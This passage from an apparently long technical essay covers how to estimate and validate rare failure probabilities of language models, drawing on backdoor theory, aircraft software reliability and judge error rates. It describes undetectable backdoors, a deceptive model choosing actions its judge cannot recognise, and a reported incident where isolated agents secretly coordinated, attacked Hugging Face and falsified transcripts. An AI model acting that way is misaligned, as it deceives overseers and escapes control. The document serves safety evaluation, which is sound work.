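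*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to some deep networks. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n) in detecting the backdoor, ignoring logarithmic factors.

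This is possible because clean networks of this type contain such pairs of inputs too. A trainer who plants a backdoor knows where some of the pairs are, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find any efficiently. Planting the backdoor doesn't raise the failure probability under D. Clean and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution, so a method that estimates p accurately for 95% of clean networks must do so for nearly 95% of backdoored ones.

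Bogdanov and colleagues report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the backdoor does. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension to language models that relies on disguising whole programs. It is far too inefficient for practical use, and even its clean networks have to contain disguised circuits. So nobody has yet proved that a practical language model can carry a backdoor that can't be found by inspecting its weights.

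### Hard cases and ordinary networks

All these theorems rule out methods that work on every network in some class, but a method could still work on most of the networks that developers train. The networks in the proofs are usually built to be difficult: one encodes an arbitrary logical formula, another scatters its failures at random, and a third checks signatures.

SAT solvers can do far better in practice than the worst case suggests. Satisfiability is as hard in theory as it was in the 1990s, but according to Meel, solvers went from handling a few hundred variables to handling millions in about twenty years. Ermon and colleagues attribute such progress to solvers that use the structure of real problems to rule out large parts of the search space at once.

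Trained networks have structure too. A model that answers one wording of a harmful request is more likely to answer similar ones, and gradients often point toward inputs that make a failure more likely. The sampler from *Iterative Unalignment* could be hundreds of times as efficient as plain sampling on rare tokens only because those events had structure it could learn.

But no theorem guarantees success on trained networks, partly because nobody has a mathematical description of what ordinary training produces precise enough for a proof. The guarantee for cumulant propagation covers random weights. Bogdanov and colleagues' result also shows that hard cases can arise without a malicious designer, since an ordinary random layer can contain inputs that no efficient search will find.

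Evidence that these methods work on trained networks therefore has to come from experiments, which mostly cover accidental failures. Somebody may have designed a hidden trigger to look like the hard cases in the proofs, so a method's record on accidental failures is weak evidence of how well it handles hidden triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume it may contain a backdoor.

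The table shows what remains of each guarantee on a large language model.

| Guarantee | What remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random XORs spread failures evenly over cells | Survives | It depends only on the XORs |
| (ε, δ) guarantee from model counting | Breaks | The formula has trillions of clauses, and the solver must list every failure in a cell |
| Proof that p is exactly zero | Breaks | It also requires a solver |
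| Lower bound from failures found in random regions | Survives | The tester can check each failure by running the model |
| Upper bound from regions without a known failure | Breaks | A heuristic search may have missed a failure |
| Unbiased importance sampling | Survives if the weights are computable | The variance can still be enormous for long outputs |
| Lower bound of p̂/20 with 95% confidence | Survives | Markov's inequality needs only an unbiased, nonnegative estimate |
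| Confidence interval from the observed variance | Breaks | The draws may contain no sign of a whole group of failures |
| Upper bound of 3/n from plain sampling | Survives | It takes about 3/p clean runs on any network |
| Upper bound of 3/(αn) from a defensive mixture | Survives if the mixing is per answer | It is weaker than the bound from plain sampling |
| Finding a failure with far fewer than 1/p black-box queries | Impossible for some models | Failures may be scattered at random |
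| Efficient estimate with a small relative error for every network | Impossible unless NP = RP | It would decide satisfiability |
| Detecting every backdoor from the weights | Impossible for some small networks, under cryptographic assumptions | No efficient inspector can tell them from clean ones |

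## What would make a tail estimate trustworthy?

Without a tight upper bound on a large model's failure probability, a tail estimate is trustworthy only if the claim is precise and the method has passed tests it could have failed. Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced the same problem for more than thirty years.

### Lessons from aircraft software

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

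In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Producing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time falls to 16 days.

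Language models are closer to this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once. The three billion clean replies needed to certify a rate below 10⁻⁹ are only a little over a day of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic. But a clean record promises less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a clean period of length t₀, should give a further clean period of length t the probability

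t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A model that has handled a day's worth of traffic without a failure therefore has an even chance of getting through the next day without one, and a 1 in 366 chance of getting through the next 365 days.

Finding and fixing failures doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the rate required for flight control after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so failure-free tests from before the fix no longer count in full. The same applies when a developer retrains a language model after red-teaming, so the estimate has to come from the final weights.

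In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. For a language model, the oracle is the judge. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that others had attributed to them. The smallest probability that testers can support depends on the system and the available evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

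### What prior confidence can add

An assessor usually knows something before testing starts, though rarely enough to justify a full probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a partial belief and then assumes the worst distribution that fits it. In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. The worst case puts 75% of the belief at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 25% at 10⁻⁴. After n clean, independent tests, the confidence is

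0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

With the 75% prior belief, confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 clean tests, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. If we make both probabilities 100,000 times smaller, to reach a bound of 10⁻⁹, the assessor needs about two billion clean tests instead of three billion. The prior belief therefore reduces the number of tests by about a third, but somebody still has to justify the 75%.

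Salako and Zhao's more surprising result is that when tests may not be independent, a long run without failures can reduce confidence in a system. Suppose a bad system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and every test in a series has the same outcome. It passes a million tests in a row with probability 0.9999. A good system, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and independent tests, does so only about once in 22,000 series. If the assessor gives the first possibility any weight, a long enough run without failures will favor it, so the conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls toward zero. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that the usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives almost the same confidence at first, so the early results don't reveal the later decline.

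In practice, the tests might be too easy, or the oracle might be missing failures. Confidence doesn't fall toward zero if the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults, though it then has a ceiling. Few people would give a language model a 70% chance of being perfect, but even with that and a 10% chance that the tests are positively correlated, confidence never gets much above 87.5%.

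*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that a system will keep running without failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related approach to language models.

### A fixed event and a judge with known errors

Suppose the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of harmless outputs. The rate at which it flags outputs is then

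m = s·p + f·(1 − p).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from this relation between the true failure rate p and the rate m measured with an imperfect judge, in slightly different notation. If p = 10⁻⁶, a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 gives m ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times too high. A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half the failures gives m = 5 × 10⁻⁷, too low by only a factor of two.

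Current judges have false-positive rates far above one in 10,000, at least on difficult material. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. Ordinary traffic is presumably easier, but *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes the judges the education company MagicSchool runs on its product, reports that even a 1% rate produces far more false alarms than real failures once those become rare. Misses can be common too. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judgments about human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and one did so about twenty times as often in one setup.

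If we know s and f, we can solve the equation for p:

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust a pass threshold. To test whether p is below α, it compares m with f + (s − f)α. With α = 10⁻⁶, f = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.9, the adjusted threshold is 1.009 × 10⁻⁴. The judge flags a model with p = α less than 1% more often than a model that never fails, so the tester has to know f extremely well. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about ten billion human-labeled harmless outputs. Even a standard error as large as p takes about a hundred million. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small human-labeled set with a large judge-labeled one, which should help much more when failures are common than when they are rare.

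For rare failures, it makes more sense to have people review every flagged output. At the rates above, they would review about 101 outputs per million, one of which is a real failure. Importance sampling makes this review easier, since 500 samples can't produce more than 500 flags. It also makes the review more important, because a harmless answer that the original model gives often can have an importance weight near 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer among 500 samples, the estimate rises by about 0.002.

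Reviewing flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures a judge missed. To find those, people can read a random sample of the proposal's unflagged answers, since the proposal's output should contain far more failures than ordinary output. MagicSchool also keeps a pool of severe cases that its judges must always mark as failures. Evaluators should measure a judge's error rates on answers like the ones it will score, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch can introduce a bias that the paper's own diagnostics would not detect. For example, a judge calibrated on a polite model's answers may behave differently on those of a deliberately unsafe one.

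A capable model that hides its intentions is a harder case. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model as the judge and compensating for its weakness by giving it more time and letting it question the stronger model and run experiments to check the answers. Even a small chance of catching each catastrophic action would be enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. But if the judge can never recognize some catastrophic actions, and the deceptive model knows which ones, that model's estimated failure probability could be as low as a harmless model's. A red team can test for this by writing harmful outputs designed to get past the judge. The estimate doesn't cover any outputs that get past every time.

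### Inputs in testing and inputs in use

Let D′ be the distribution of inputs after release and p′ the failure probability under it. If no input is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D, then

p′ = Σ D′(x)I(x) ≤ K · Σ D(x)I(x) = Kp.

With p = 10⁻⁹ and K = 100, p′ is at most 10⁻⁷. For a model with random outputs, I(x) is the probability that input x leads to a failure, and the same bound holds.

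An attacker can make K as large as they like. Someone who keeps sending a single failing prompt gives it a probability near 1, and if its probability under D was 10⁻³⁰, K is about 10³⁰ and the bound is useless. A more realistic version separates out such traffic. If inputs that exceed the ratio K make up a share η of real use, they can add at most η to the failure probability, so

p′ ≤ Kp + η.

If one message in a million comes from a successful attacker, η is 10⁻⁶, and lowering p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² barely changes the bound. A claim about real use therefore needs figures for both η and p.

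A tester can refute a claimed K by comparing each category's share of the test prompts with its share of real traffic. If coding questions are 1% of the test prompts and 20% of real traffic, K is at least 20. Matching shares don't confirm a small K, though, because the wording within a category can still differ. The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested show how much wording can matter.

The Alignment Research Center suggests handling some attacks by treating a red team's way of producing inputs as a probability distribution. Testers can then estimate how likely the red team is to produce an input that causes a failure, even if it has never done so. The estimate applies to that red team and is of little use for predicting how often a better one would succeed.

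### Queries that affect each other

The expected number of failures is the sum of each query's failure probability, even if the queries depend on one another, provided that each probability is the same as in real use. That condition fails when testers study agents one at a time and the agents later interact.

This happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments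 that put their own tasks at risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-million chance of starting something harmful. If the agents are isolated, the expected number of harmful agents is 0.0012. If each agent that starts something harmful draws in 700 others, the expected number is about 0.84. Tests of single agents would give the same result in both cases.

When agents interact, it makes sense to treat a run of the whole system as one observation, even if it involves 1,200 agents. Showing that fewer than one run in a thousand fails then takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The judge also needs records that the agents can't alter. Agents had falsified some part of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though always on a small scale.

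Dependence can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester samples 10,000 answers to each of 300 prompts and sees no failure. Only the 300 prompts are independent draws from D, and as many as 1% of all prompts could fail every time, so the valid upper bound on p is about 1%. Applying the rule of three to all three million answers would give a bound of 10⁻⁶, which is ten thousand times too low. Angell and colleagues also assume that new queries are independent in their forecast, but they aren't when users reword a request after each refusal.

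Safeguards can share weaknesses too. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and a filter misses one harmful text in 1,000. The chance that a harmful answer gets through is 10⁻⁷ only if the filter does as well on this model's failures as on the texts in its own test. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. A tester can check the filter by running it on the failures that importance sampling has found.

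### Checking the method where the answer is known

Anyone reporting a tail estimate should say whether it is a point estimate, a lower bound or an upper bound, and what assumptions it depends on. Bounds are easier to test than point estimates. If a method gives 95% bounds for 100 unrelated events with known probabilities, about five of the bounds should be wrong, and more than ten would be wrong by chance only about 1% of the time. For point estimates, testers should decide beforehand how heavily to penalize overestimates and underestimates, because that choice can change which method ranks higher.

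The easiest check is to compare estimates with brute force on events common enough to count. Angell and colleagues did this down to about 10⁻⁴. Testers can check rarer events on small models, and the targets in Parulekar and Liu's experiments had known probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli warn against relying too heavily on agreement at moderate rates. Such a comparison can expose a bad method, but passing it gives little reason to believe that a method stays accurate at rates thousands of times lower.

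Testers can get reference values for rare outputs of a large model without waiting for the outputs to appear, because they can compute the exact probability that the model starts its answer with any given text. Suppose an opening has probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, and half of 1,000 continuations sampled after it are harmful. Harmful answers with that opening then have an estimated probability of 10⁻⁷, with a standard error of about 3%. The whole event includes these answers, so an estimate far below 10⁻⁷ for it must be wrong.

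Another check is to build several proposals by different methods. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations, and they mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives. Agreement between the estimates helps, but proposals built from the same set of harmful examples may miss the same failures. A more informative check is to calculate the importance weight of each failure found with one proposal under the others. In the bell-curve example, a single known failure from the second region would reveal the problem because its weight would be enormous. Failures from red-teaming or user reports work just as well. If a known failure's weight is larger than n·p̂, drawing it once would have more than doubled the estimate.

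The most demanding check is to plant a failure whose probability is known. One team trains a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, and puts the phrase in one test input in ten million. The team can measure how often the phrase triggers the misbehavior by adding it to ordinary inputs. If it does so 80% of the time, the planted failure has probability 8 × 10⁻⁸. A second team then estimates the failure probabilities of several models without knowing which ones have a planted failure or how likely it is. A method fails the check if it gives the same estimate for models with and without a planted failure.

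Even if the second team detects 20 plants out of 20, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would detect at least 86% of plants of the same kind. That figure doesn't apply to a backdoor that someone designed to be undetectable, because such a backdoor is of a different kind.

### One claim, line by line

Suppose a developer reports that the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁷, estimated from 500 reweighted samples. The table compares this hypothetical claim with each requirement.

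| Requirement | A test that could fail | The claim as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed event and judge | People review all flagged answers and a sample of the rest | Leaves "harmful" undefined and gives no error rates |
| A stated input distribution | Compare the test prompts with real traffic | Names no prompts |
| An account of dependence | Test the whole system, and count independent prompts | Treats each answer as isolated |
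| A stated kind of number | Count how often the method's bounds miss known values | Gives a point estimate without bounds |
| Validation near the claimed rate | Estimate planted failures near 10⁻⁷ blind | Reports none |
| The model that people will use | Repeat the estimate on the final weights | Names no version |

If the claim concerns one prompt, an average of 10⁻⁷ over 500 samples means that the weights of the flagged answers add up to 5 × 10⁻⁵. No flagged answer can have a weight above that total, so the proposal made each one at least 20,000 times as likely as the original model does. The sample therefore contains no failures that the proposal made only a hundred or a thousand times as likely. A large effective sample size wouldn't rule out the existence of such failures, because it reflects only the answers that the proposal produced.

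Unless people reviewed the flags, 10⁻⁷ estimates how often the judge flags the original model's answers, rightly or wrongly. The developer can easily test that estimate by running the judge on 100,000 ordinary answers to the same prompt. If the estimate is right, there is only about a 1% chance of any flag. A judge with one false alarm in 10,000 answers would raise about ten flags, which would show that the estimated flag rate is roughly a thousand times too low. If people did review the flags, the developer should say so, because the number then describes harm that people confirmed.

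Markov's inequality gives p ≥ 5 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, provided the developer fixed the proposal before drawing the samples. The upper bound for any mixture of this size is no lower than 1.2%, even if half the answers came from the original model. The 500 samples are therefore compatible with values of p from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to at least 1.2%, a more than two-million-fold range.

For a single prompt, a large developer could check an estimate of 10⁻⁷ directly by sampling a hundred million answers in the ordinary way. If the estimate is right, about ten of them should be failures. At 200 tokens each, the answers would total 20 billion tokens, less than a minute of the traffic Google reported in 2025. People might have to review 10,000 false alarms. Checking an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ this way would multiply both the sampling and the reviewing by a thousand, so the developer would have to rely on planted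 failures instead.

The evidence could support a longer version: "For this prompt and this version of the model, we estimate that the probability of an answer that reviewers confirm as harmful is 10⁻⁷. With 95% confidence, it is at least 5 × 10⁻⁹. We have no useful upper bound and have not tested the method on failures this rare."
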